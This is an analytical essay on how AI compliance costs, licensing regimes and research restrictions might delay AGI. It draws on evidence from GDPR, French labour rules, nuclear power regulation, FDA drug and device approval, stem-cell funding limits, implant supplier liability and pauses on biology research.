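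Alexander then asked some people at AI companies whether this seemed right. They told him most of the cost would be in "complexity, personnel, and delay", and suggested 1 percent of training costs as an overall figure. He thinks the next round of demands, for outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1 percent.

The weakest number in this calculation is the cost of training. If a run costs $2.5 billion and the company needs the same tests, the 1 percent becomes 10 percent. Alexander also doesn't say how many people he asked or how they arrived at their answer. On the other hand, the 1 percent includes work that companies would do without a law, which can't count as a cost of the law. Rohit Krishnan, who disagrees with Alexander about the consequences, points out that the major laboratories already spend enormous sums on testing and monitoring their models.

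Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reaches a similar conclusion but gives no dollar estimate. A law that applies only above a threshold of training compute covers only companies that can afford enormous training runs, so compliance should be a small fraction of their spending. He wrote that only a few companies could carry out such runs, each only once or twice a year. They already assess the risks while planning a run, and he doesn't think sharing that assessment with a government would be much extra work.

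Industry estimates can be far larger because they measure effects beyond developers' own costs. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, calculated in 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the group's assumptions about adoption and productivity. Even if the estimate is right, it concerns how quickly businesses would use AI and gives almost no information about how quickly developers would build AGI.

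Alexander draws the same distinction. His example of a burdensome law is Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which required yearly assessments from schools, hospitals and businesses that used AI to make decisions. He thought it would scare small organisations away from AI but hardly affect the companies that train the models. Colorado replaced it in May 2026 with a law based on notifying people, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A law like the original could still delay AGI a little by reducing developers' revenue.

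### Krishnan's objection

In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Krishnan argues that a budget doesn't show how much AI laws burden a developer. Alexander's calculation works only if a company can keep compliance work separate from everything else, which Krishnan thinks no organisation can do. Engineers have to explain their work to the evaluators, managers have to wait for approval, and people become cautious about what they start. He argues that this "coordination friction" slows down the whole company, including people who do no compliance work.

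Krishnan gives the example of Facebook, whose legal department has about 2,000 people out of a staff of 80,000. He believes the department slows the business down by far more than its 2.5 percent share of the staff, but allows that it probably also prevents enough trouble to be worthwhile.

Alexander replied in the comments at Strange Loop Canon that his figure already includes friction. He said the tests alone cost 0.1 percent, and he had multiplied that by ten because people at the companies told him about complexity and delay, so adding more for friction would count it twice. Krishnan was happy to accept 1 to 2 percent as an insider's view of the extra cost, but he treats friction as a limit on how fast the organisation can move, while Alexander treats it as a tax.

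So the two men largely agree about the cost and disagree about how much time it takes, which makes an enormous difference to AGI. Suppose first that the law works like a tax and takes 1 percent of a developer's compute budget every year. If compute grows fivefold a year, the formula for a one-off cut gives

ln(1 / 0.99) / ln(5) = 0.0062 years,

or a little over two days. Even a loss of 10 percent would cost only 24 days.

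Now suppose the law adds two weeks to every 120-day development cycle, and nobody can do anything else useful in those two weeks. Each cycle takes 134 days instead of 120, so 60 months of work takes

60 × 134 / 120 = 67 months.

That is about 90 times the delay from the tax. The developer loses another two weeks in every cycle, and growth in compute doesn't make up for the lost time.

| What the law takes | Delay if AGI is 60 months away | Delay if AGI is 12 months away |
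|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of the compute budget | 2 days | 2 days |
| 1.2 days of every 120-day cycle | 18 days | 4 days |
| 7 days of every cycle | 3.5 months | 3 weeks |
| 14 days of every cycle | 7 months | 6 weeks |

Over 60 months, a 1 percent loss of speed, shown in the second row, causes eight times as much delay as a 1 percent loss of budget. It therefore matters which kind of loss the people Alexander consulted meant. If they were pricing staff time, their 1 percent could understate the delay to the next model.

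The 1 percent estimate probably doesn't leave out a delay of two weeks in every cycle, however. A company that stopped work for that long would lose almost 12 percent of its working time, and its engineers and chips would both sit idle. Insiders who expected this would hardly have put the cost at 1 percent. Krishnan's objection implies a delay of seven months only if their estimate is too low by a factor of more than ten.

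The size of Facebook's legal department doesn't show that AI laws slow developers. Krishnan doesn't measure how much the department slows the company, and he later said he had pieced together its size from older figures. Much of a social media company's legal work also concerns products, users and advertising, while a training run involves fewer people outside the company.

Krishnan also worries that compliance work would put off the very young researchers labs want to hire. A reader who knows many such researchers replied that the work is mostly evaluating language models, which people are generally happy to do.

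The American laws seem much closer to the top of the table than the bottom. Developers can write a safety policy while a model trains, and an auditor can read the documents for one model while engineers build the next. Most of the tests come before a release. A rule that made developers wait for approval before each training run would be harder to schedule around, because everything else depends on the training run. Belfield suggests that regulators might eventually require such approval, as they already do for rocket launches.

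### Small rules and larger ones

A law that costs developers little can still affect when AGI arrives by changing which laws follow it. Krishnan fears a ratchet, in which sensible early rules create a regulatory apparatus that then expands. His examples are the regulation of finance after 2008 and of aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On this view, some of the delay caused by California's next AI law would count as delay from SB 53.

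Alexander expects the opposite, because governments overreact after a catastrophe and a modest law that prevents one might also prevent a much harsher law. For example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an AI accident that leads to a one-year delay. A law that halved this chance would save 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 months on average, or 18 days. If the law itself delayed AGI by two days, it would bring the expected date of AGI forward by about 16 days overall.

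Both mechanisms are plausible, and their examples overlap. The rules of 2001 and 2008 followed disasters, which fits Alexander's account at least as well as Krishnan's. The White House seems worried about the ratchet. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that a new federal task force will consider whether laboratories should be legally required to report security breaches, but also what excessive regulation might do.

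For a delay-only regulator, today's laws would be nearly worthless except as a first step towards stricter ones.

### What compliance did to innovation in other industries

Economists have measured the effect of general business regulation more carefully than anyone has measured the effect of AI laws. One of the best studies, *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023) by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, covers France, where many labour rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. So a firm with 48 employees has a reason not to invent anything that would make it grow.

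The economists used records covering all French firms and found that the share of firms that innovate falls sharply just below the threshold. When demand for their products rose for reasons outside their control, firms normally innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less.

They then fitted a model of economic growth to these patterns. In the model, the rules act like a tax of about 2.5 percent on profits and reduce innovation in the whole economy by about 5.4 percent. Most of the loss comes from firms innovating less, and only a small part from there being more small firms and fewer new ones. The rules reduced incremental inventions but didn't seem to reduce radical ones.

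Innovation fell by a percentage roughly twice the tax rate. If the same ratio held for AI developers, a 1 percent cost would slow progress by about 2.2 percent, and 60 months of work would take about 61.3 months. That delay of about six weeks is much longer than Alexander's two days but far short of seven months.

Six weeks is probably too long. A French firm can avoid the rules by staying small, but a developer that kept its training runs below 10^26 operations would soon stop being a frontier developer. Frontier companies also spend heavily now in the hope of huge profits later, so a slightly smaller profit may not change their plans much. And if AGI needs a few radical inventions more than many small ones, the French results suggest that ordinary regulation wouldn't hold back the radical ones. But the study supports part of Krishnan's case, since it found that innovation fell by more than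 the cost alone would suggest.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, took effect in 2018, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by half. Using a model of how people choose apps and why developers make them, they estimated that the law would eventually reduce app use by about a third.

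Some of the fall may have had other causes, because a comparison of the years before and after a law can also pick up unrelated changes from the same period. The larger problem for predicting AGI is that a typical app developer is very different from OpenAI. Many apps earn almost nothing, so a few thousand euros in legal fees is enough to make one not worth keeping. No plausible compliance bill would make a company that spends billions on each model give up, so the study is of little use for predicting how such a company would respond.

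The GDPR also took away the freely available personal data that apps used. An AI law that restricted training data might therefore slow frontier developers more than one that required safety reports, even if both cost the same to follow.

### Do the rules protect the largest companies?

Fixed costs are easier for large companies to bear. Alexander's $25 million of testing would be 0.1 percent of a $25 billion training run and 25 percent of a $100 million one. In September 2026, several heads of frontier companies were asking for regulation, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei also wanted an exemption from antitrust law so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" and, according to Mondaq, warned that this could look like "moat digging", meaning the companies would be creating barriers against smaller rivals.

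The GDPR provides some evidence for this effect. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the overall change had faded by the end of 2018, although it lasted longer in advertising.

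Lawmakers have tried to avoid this with thresholds. Salib notes that very few start-ups have nine-figure computing budgets, and those that do can probably afford to write and follow a safety plan. The FRONTIER Act's threshold works similarly. Such laws burden the leaders and spare most of their challengers, which gives those challengers an advantage, at least until they reach the threshold.

Matt Schruers, the head of the trade group CCIA, warned that inconsistent state laws burden smaller businesses most and could make some services withdraw from certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His examples were mostly about online safety, such as laws that require age checks while limiting the data a company may use for them. CCIA has also fought state AI laws, including one in Connecticut, so the technology industry as a whole doesn't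 seem to welcome them.

Even if regulation did keep smaller companies from competing with the leaders, it might not delay AGI. If the excluded companies were years behind, the leaders would reach AGI on the same date without them. The leaders might even reach it sooner, because they could hire the researchers and rent the data centres that their smaller rivals would have used. But they might also slow down, because a company with fewer rivals close behind has less reason to hurry.

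A stricter rule on the leading companies would cause more delay if it were combined with barriers to new companies, because the barriers would hold back some of the developers who might otherwise overtake the leaders, at least within the same country. A delay-only regulator would welcome that. A good regulator would have to weigh the added delay against higher prices and fewer companies to choose from, and would have reason to share Ferguson's suspicion if the leaders got their exemption and then never slowed down.

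## What licensing did to nuclear power, drugs and medical devices

Today's AI laws don't make developers wait for permission to train a model, but companies in some other industries have needed permission for decades. In the United States, a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build a reactor, and approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug or a high-risk medical device. The history of these agencies shows how much licensing can slow a technology when the regulator's goal is to protect the public rather than to cause delay.

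### Queues and rising requirements

Licensing can delay a technology by making products wait for a decision. If every new drug waits two years, each one reaches patients two years late, but once the first drugs are approved, as many arrive each year as before.

The regulator can also require larger trials or more paperwork. This makes each project more expensive, and companies drop the projects that no longer look profitable. Fewer products then reach the market each year, so for as long as the rule lasts, the technology falls further behind where it would have been without it. If the chance of a breakthrough is proportional to the number of projects, halving that number doubles the average wait.

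A queue does more harm to progress when each product builds on the last. Suppose AGI is n model generations away. A developer waits w months for permission to train each generation, and can fill p of those months with useful preparation. If w is larger than p, the total delay is

n × (w − p) months.

With five generations, a six-month wait and four months of preparation, AGI arrives 10 months late.

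### Nuclear power

The NRC's task is to prevent accidents that release radiation. During the 1970s, its standards for building reactors grew more specific, down to how workers placed concrete and tested steel bars. It also began stationing inspectors permanently at building sites. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, it required more documents to prove that builders had followed the rules.

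Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, examined the costs of 107 American plants. They used overnight cost, which leaves out interest as if the plant were built in one night, and so misses part of the cost of a long wait. Even by this measure, the cost of a plant more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Repeating a design didn't lower costs. In three of the four standard designs they studied, the first plant was the cheapest.

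To find out why, they compared detailed accounts for one type of plant in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 percent of the increase, although the reactor design hadn't changed. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, cites this figure to argue that growing regulation made plants harder to build. That is plausible, but a badly managed project also needs more engineers and supervisors. The government database behind the accounts lists new safety rules as a cause, along with constant design changes, work that had to be redone, and low morale.

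Eash-Gates and colleagues then looked more closely at the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around a reactor. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and they attribute roughly 30 percent of the rise to safety staff and inspectors interfering with work on site. This figure covers only the containment building, whose direct cost was 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, so it is not regulation's share of the rise in the cost of nuclear power. It also leaves out less direct effects of the rules, such as redesigns that served safety among other goals.

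Some of the waste had little to do with safety. In a survey at six plants, skilled workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mostly because of poor management. More than a quarter of the lost time came from missing materials and tools. But the amount of steel and concrete workers installed per hour fell sharply between 1979 and 1980, just after the Three Mile Island accident. Regulation probably explains a substantial part of the rise in cost, but the study can't be used to calculate its share for a whole plant.

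Construction also took longer, and after 1979 companies stopped starting new plants for decades. Only two projects have begun since the 1990s. The owners of one, in South Carolina, abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The estimated cost of the other, at the Vogtle site in Georgia, rose from $14 billion to $25 billion by 2020. Workers there placed concrete at about a tenth of the speed that industry guidelines assumed. Vogtle's two new reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late.

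Other countries did better for long periods. Since 1990, China, Japan and South Korea have built reactors faster than the world median. Costs in Japan were stable from 1980 to 2011, and costs in France fell when the same company built the same model repeatedly. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke concludes from such contrasts that the American cost increase came from policy choices and was not inevitable.

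These contrasts don't isolate the effect of regulation, though, because the countries also had different builders, more standard designs and more government support. Few have independently checked cost figures. Recent projects in Finland, France and Britain have run far over budget under their own regulators. So a country can license reactors without making them as slow to build and expensive as American ones, but it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from better rules.

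### Drugs

The evidence on drugs is better because a single law changed the requirements on a known date. Since 1938, the FDA had checked new drugs for safety before sale, and it had at most 180 days to object. In 1962, Congress removed the deadline and required companies to prove that each drug worked. It also gave the FDA power to regulate drug tests on people.

The main aim was to stop companies from selling useless drugs at high prices. Congress might not have acted without thalidomide, which had caused severe birth defects in Europe, but the FDA had kept that drug off the American market under the old law.

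Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a chemical formula nobody had sold before. American companies introduced 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970, a fall of 61 percent.

He then estimated how many would have appeared without the law. In his model, companies aim to sell a certain number of formulas, which depends on how many prescriptions pharmacies have recently filled and how much people spend on doctors. Each year, the companies close part of the gap between that target and the number already on sale. He fitted the model to data from 1948–62, and it predicted 41 new drugs a year after 1962. He concluded that the law accounted for the entire fall.

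According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act*, Peltzman's 1974 book estimated that the law delayed the drugs that did get through by two years or more. By his figures, the law also cut the number of drugs that got through by a factor of about 2.6.

Critics thought he had blamed the law for too much. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, point out that his method attributes to regulation everything that his two measures of demand don't explain. Companies might also have used up the easy discoveries of the 1950s, and better toxicology might have led them to do longer tests even if no rule required it.

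Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and drug companies. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that companies would have investigated fewer venturesome drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing" for a couple of years.

The size of the fall also depends on the starting point. The number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's model attributes that drop to changes in demand and predicts a recovery that did not happen. Someone who doubts the model could instead compare 16 with 27, a fall of about 40 percent.

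The evidence doesn't give much support to the FDA's defence that the missing drugs were mostly unimportant. Expert reviewers rated fewer than 10 percent of new drugs as ineffective both before and after 1962, so the law hadn't mainly removed ineffective drugs. Drugs introduced from 1957 to 1961 made up 20 percent of prescription drug sales at the end of that period, while those introduced from 1967 to 1971 made up 5.5 percent at the end of theirs.

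Another economist, Martin Baily, tried to separate the law's effect from that of the shortage of easy discoveries. His estimates imply that the law alone multiplied the research spending needed for each new drug by 3.8. When Grabowski and colleagues repeated the calculation with five more years of data, the shortage no longer had a detectable effect, and the multiple implied for the law rose to almost 10. Because the estimate changed so much, it is poor evidence for any particular number.

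Britain is a better comparison because its companies had access to the same science and thalidomide had affected it directly, but it didn't require proof that drugs worked until 1971. Peltzman cites figures showing that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. American introductions therefore fell by 54 percent relative to British ones.

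That may understate the effect, since British companies also developed drugs for the American market and American companies supplied many of Britain's drugs. In 1963 Britain introduced safety reviews before sale, but Grabowski and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on how many drugs British companies discovered per pound of research. With only eleven years of British data, they could have missed a modest effect. Still, a worldwide shortage of ideas can't easily explain why the United States fell so far behind Britain. The requirement to prove that drugs worked probably reduced the number of new drugs in the United States by about half.

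Some of the work moved abroad. After 1962, American drug companies launched a growing share of their discoveries first in Britain, or only in Britain. But the shift took years, and the number of American discoveries still fell. The American market was so large that its rules also affected research done abroad by companies that hoped to sell in the United States.

### Medical devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices, the riskiest, generally need evidence from clinical studies before sale. Makers of most Class II devices only have to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Makers of Class I devices usually just register their factory. In a survey of 204 companies, most of them young, getting a device through the FDA cost an average of $75 million in Class III and $24 million in Class II.

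The economist Ariel Stern compared pioneers, the first companies to enter a new market for high-risk medical devices, with the companies that followed. Pioneers' devices spent about seven months, or roughly a third, longer in approval. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that this delay was 16 to 21 percent of the time a pioneer could expect to have the market to itself. Companies short of money were 25 to 52 percent less common among pioneers than among followers.

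Stern found that reviewers' unfamiliarity with the technology explained little of the extra time it took to approve the first device of its kind. Approval got faster once the FDA published objective guidelines on what a company had to show, so much of the wait came from uncertainty about the requirements. This part of the delay serves no safety purpose. A good regulator would remove it by publishing guidelines early, while a delay-only regulator would leave the requirements vague.

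*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) examines 12 cases in which the FDA, on its own initiative, moved an established type of device from Class III to the less strictly regulated Class II. One of these was soft contact lenses. Rogers compared each type with similar ones that stayed in their class or moved much later. Patents and applications for new devices rose by 140 to 337 percent, depending on the measure and the comparison group. If stricter rules have an equal and opposite effect, they slow innovation in a device type by a factor of roughly 2.4 to 4.4.

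The timing of the increase helps to separate the rules' effect on existing products from their effect on new research. Applications jumped as soon as the lighter rules took effect, partly because companies already had products that hadn't been worth taking through the old process. Patents rose gradually over several years, which suggests that the strict rules had also kept companies from starting research. A regulator who lifts a licensing rule should therefore expect some immediate applications for existing products, while new research recovers slowly. Rogers found no effect on closely related devices, so inventors don't seem to have just switched from one type to another.

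Moving a device from Class II to Class I had a smaller effect. Patents rose by 62 percent, but the increase wasn't statistically significant in Rogers's preferred comparison. Most of the discouraging effect on innovation seems to come from the strictest level of review.

Twelve moves is a small sample, and some of the results are uncertain. Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, called the safety results for these moves in an earlier version of the paper mixed and somewhat noisy. In the current version, serious injuries and deaths didn't rise significantly. The FDA also chose device types that looked relatively safe. Rogers says his estimates concern improvements to existing technologies, not the invention of radically new ones.

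Europe recently tightened its own device rules, but the evidence that this reduced innovation is weaker. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the claim rested largely on companies' self-reports until two contributions appeared that year. One is a model in which longer approval uses up more of a patent's life. It estimates that three extra years of protection for high-risk devices would raise development effort by about 13 percent.

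Safety rules for drugs and devices delayed innovation a great deal, even though nobody wanted the delay. This supports Grace's premise that regulation usually slows things down. But these regulators were well informed and had precise powers over a step that no company could skip.

### The case for expecting a nuclear outcome

Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied technologies that societies held back from, thinks AI could stall as nuclear power did. From 1978 until 2023, the United States built no new nuclear plants because regulators kept adding requirements until new plants were unprofitable. The rest of the economy kept growing. Heninger suggests that someone told in 1978 about the coming halt might have expected a nuclear war or an economic collapse to cause it.

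He argues that the effect spread beyond the United States because innovation depends on a few clusters of skilled people, and a cluster destroyed by regulation usually doesn't reappear in another country. Other countries can copy an existing reactor much more easily than they can invent a better one, so regulation is better at preventing innovation than at stopping a finished technology from spreading. He adds that even countries now building plants use designs from before 1970.

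On this view, stopping AI for decades wouldn't require a world government, because a few countries could restrict most of the supply of advanced chips. A handful of companies control key steps in making those chips. Capital and talent would then move to other fields, and algorithms would also improve more slowly. Heninger accepts that researchers can do AI work remotely and can copy a finished system instantly. He thinks most of his examples support pauses of about 50 years, and he finds little evidence about longer ones.

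After 1978, companies still finished many reactors that they had already started, and nuclear plants supplied about 20 percent of American electricity in 2019. Designers also kept developing new reactors, such as the newer Westinghouse model at Vogtle, whose passive cooling works without operators in an emergency. China and South Korea kept building reactors while the United States did not.

A bigger problem is that reactors already worked in the 1950s, before regulation limited how many more the country built. The equivalent for AI would be a law that kept companies from using AGI widely after one of them had created it. Such a law would have an enormous effect on the economy, but it wouldn't change when AGI was first created.

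Nuclear power also had close substitutes, since a utility that gave up on a reactor could sell the same electricity from coal or gas. A developer has nothing similar to sell in place of AGI, and a government that expects AGI to decide its military position won't accept an older model instead. Heninger replies that governments don't know AGI will bring these benefits and hear similar promises about many technologies. That reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now, when companies earn tens of billions of dollars a year from AI.

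His point about clusters is less vulnerable to these objections. The drug evidence supports it, since research didn't simply move to Britain when American rules tightened. The point may apply less to AI because China already has strong developers, who wouldn't need to start from nothing.

### What an AI licence would control

Proposals to license AI differ in what the developer needs permission to do. Belfield describes a path to both main types. Companies would first tell the government about large training runs in advance. They would then have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear operators already do. Regulators would approve each run only at a later stage.

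Separately, he suggests a "release gate". Regulators would see the results of independent tests and could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before the public got the model. A company that refused to take part could lose the right to buy large numbers of advanced chips.

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union requires either kind of licence by law. US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework in 2023 that included licences for developers of advanced models, but Congress didn't adopt it. Among current proposals, the risk ceiling of Lifland and colleagues comes close to a licence for development.

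China has had something like a release gate since 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register a chatbot before offering it to the public. Chinese developers have still continued to train stronger models.

Requiring approval before an AI model is released would give regulators much less control over development than drug approval does, even though both control what the public can buy. A drug company has to test a drug on people to find out whether it works, and the FDA controls those tests. An AI developer can train a model, test it and use it for research before releasing it. Of the proposals here, only a licence for training or for internal use would give regulators comparable control.

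The loss of projects that Peltzman and Rogers measured would probably also be smaller in AI. Rogers found the largest gains among small companies with little FDA experience, which suggests that they had been held back most. A $75 million approval would put many such companies out of business but would add only 0.3 percent to the cost of a $25 billion training run. Drug testing also became far more expensive, while AI testing so far has not. One estimate put the cost of developing a new drug at $1.2 million in 1962 and $11.5 million ten years later.

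The wait for approval could be worse for AI, though. Every frontier model is the first of its kind, so each might face the extra wait that Stern found for pioneering devices, while regulators work out what to ask for. A seven-month wait used up about a fifth of a pioneering device's time alone on the market. AI companies replace their models so often that the same wait could use up most of a model's time as a leading product and take away much of the revenue for building the next one.

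How soon a licence takes effect may matter as much as how strict it is. The nuclear rules accumulated over more than a decade, but the drug law worked much faster. Peltzman estimated that it reduced the number of new drugs by 15 in 1963, its first full year, and by an average of 25 a year over the whole period.

Suppose AGI was 12 months away and training licensing slowed AI progress by a factor of 2.5, close to the figures for drugs and devices. If licensing took effect immediately, the remaining work would take 30 months, a delay of 18 months. If Congress and the new agency needed nine months to set it up, only three months of work would remain when it took effect. That work would take 7.5 months, a delay of 4.5 months.

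## How rules discourage research they do not forbid

A licence requirement delays the work it covers, but rules can also discourage research that remains legal, because researchers drop projects that have become too risky or costly. Slower algorithmic progress is the main thing that could delay AGI, and that progress depends on what researchers choose to study.

### Why researchers drop legal projects

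Suppose a project is worth 100 to a laboratory, and there is a 5 percent chance that a court will later decide a new law covers it. If losing in court would cost 3,000, the expected loss is 0.05 × 3,000 = 150, which is more than the project is worth, so the laboratory drops it even though it is probably legal. If a lawyer could settle the question in advance for 20, the laboratory could proceed only if the project was legal, and would gain 0.95 × 100 − 20 = 75 on average. But a small laboratory may not be able to afford the advice, and some laws are too vague for any lawyer to say whether they apply.

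A government can also discourage research by refusing to pay for it. Scientists then have to spend time raising money elsewhere, and some switch to a neighbouring topic or find partners abroad. If the field gets a bad name, their leaving can lead others to leave too. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) cites earlier research suggesting that scientists' commitment to a field depends partly on its size and legitimacy.

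### Limits on stem-cell funding

In 1998, scientists in Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Many people objected because the work involved destroying embryos. In August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal grants for research on existing lines of these cells, but not on new ones. Scientists could still work on new lines with other funding.

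The approved lines were of limited use for developing treatments because mouse cells had contaminated most of them. Researchers with federal grants who also wanted to study new lines had to set up a separate laboratory. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute says he is limiting his work in the field because it takes time and resources away from other things.

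To measure the effect, Furman and colleagues counted how many papers each year cited 16 important papers on embryonic stem cells from before the policy. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. That field also had its breakthrough in 1998, but the policy didn't affect it. They compared American authors with authors elsewhere in both fields.

American output on embryonic stem cells was about 51 percent lower than expected in 2001, 59 percent lower in 2002–03 and 29 percent lower in 2004–07. By 2007 the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant. If expected output was the same every year, the total loss was

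0.51 + 2 × 0.59 + 4 × 0.29 = 2.85 years

of American research. Getting back to the normal rate didn't recover this work. For that, American scientists would have had to exceed the normal rate later.

The study compares the United States with other countries, so it doesn't show how much the whole field lost. If Americans would otherwise have done half the work and nobody replaced any of it, the field lost about 1.4 years.

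It is also unclear how much of the fall the policy itself caused. A paper typically appears six months to a year after the project starts, so a policy announced in August can't explain most of a fall in that year's papers. But the new administration had already frozen pending grant applications after the disputed election of 2000. Furman and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting uncertainty may have put scientists off more than the final rules did. Those rules provided the first federal grants for this research, although scientists had hoped for more.

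With other kinds of stem-cell research as the comparison, a clear American shortfall appeared only in 2002–03. The rules may have discouraged that research too, since many laboratories worked with several kinds of stem cells. Or something else may have held back American stem-cell science in general.

Scientists at the top 25 American universities lost an average of 33 percent, compared with 46 percent for others, and recovered almost completely after 2003. They found it easier to attract private money. Harvard, for example, set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001.

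The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* presents the argument that the policy increased funding worldwide because it prompted states, companies and charities to step in. Funding may have increased, but American output fell for several years before it began to recover. New Jersey made the first state grants only in December 2005, when the recovery had already begun.

### Lawsuits that reached the suppliers

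In June 1990, Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after surgeons found that its implants were breaking apart. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each implant. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost the company more than $40 million. Other suppliers faced similar lawsuits over silicone breast implants.

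DuPont stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants of any kind, including heart valves, although no court had told anyone to stop developing heart valves. Other large suppliers also left the market, and about 60 percent of the suppliers in one survey were unwilling to serve implant makers.

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) explains the suppliers' decision with a simple model. The value of a unit of the material to potential buyers, net of their own development costs, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The supplier expects to lose *l* in liability on each unit it sells. Its most profitable price is (1 + *l*) / 2, and at that price a share (1 − *l*) / 2 of potential buyers buy the material and innovate. That share is half without liability and a quarter when *l* is 0.5. When *l* reaches 1, the supplier can't make a profit and leaves the market.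 If it earns most of its money in other markets, leaving hardly affects its own research.

They tested this by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, where product failures could have reduced innovation directly. After 1990, patents for the remaining implants fell by 36 percent relative to other devices. The yearly loss was about four times as large in 1995 as in 1990, probably because suppliers left gradually.

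The suppliers' own patents on polymers did not fall. American implant makers also lost ground to foreign competitors, who had better access to foreign suppliers. A general loss of interest in implants is therefore a less likely cause of the decline in implant patents. The number of highly cited patents fell too, so the decline was not limited to minor patents.

In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability as long as they had no part in designing or making the implant and their material wasn't defective. Four to five years later, implant patenting had returned to its normal level relative to other devices. It didn't rise above that level, so the missing inventions seem to have been lost rather than postponed. Galasso and Luo consider this part of their evidence only suggestive, because implant makers had also been looking for new suppliers and offering them stronger guarantees.

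Courts already tended to protect suppliers of general-purpose materials before 1998, as DuPont's victories show. But a supplier had to go through years of litigation to get that protection, whereas the 1998 law let it ask for an early dismissal. Suppliers seem to have cared more about how quickly they could get out of a lawsuit than about whether they would eventually win.

### Research pauses in biology

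The halt to recombinant DNA research that AI Impacts cited covered only part of the field. According to *Trust in Science*, the scientists who called for it in a 1974 letter named two types of experiment: adding genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins to self-copying DNA, and joining self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses. A meeting at Asilomar, California, partly lifted the halt in February 1975.

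According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale warned at an earlier Asilomar meeting that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and make research take longer. Such precautions could slow even the experiments that the guidelines allowed. Moving abroad may not have helped researchers much, because *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a European committee that worked on guidelines for both the United States and Western Europe from 1975 to 1980.

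Later pauses concerned gain-of-function research, which gives a virus or other organism new abilities. Two laboratories had made a dangerous bird flu spread more easily among mammals, hoping to learn which genetic changes public health officials should watch for. In early 2012, flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such work. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* reports that the pause lasted more than eight months.

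In October 2014, the American government paused its funding for experiments that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. A scientist had to predict an experiment's result to know whether the pause covered it. The pause applied to every federal agency and had no fixed end date. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, an agency could grant an exception only if the research was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. The government lifted the pause in December 2017.

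Vaccine researchers also had reason to be careful. Ping et al. (2015), in *Development of high-yield influenza A virus vaccine viruses*, state that they completed all their experiments before the government announced the pause. This suggests that they saw a need to address the timing of their work, but it doesn't show that anyone abandoned a vaccine project. None of these accounts includes an estimate of how much permitted research the pauses prevented.

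### Why some losses last longer

American stem-cell research recovered before President Obama lifted the funding limits in 2009, but implant research recovered only after Congress changed the law. Money is probably easier to replace than an essential material. A private grant can pay for the same equipment as a federal one, but an implant maker that lost its polymer had to find another that was safe to leave inside a patient.

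Foreign partners and suppliers reduced the loss in both cases, but they would help less if other countries adopted the same rule. The stem-cell case also suggests that scientists can continue their work through foreign collaborations without emigrating, which makes it harder to tell from where scientists live whether research has moved abroad.

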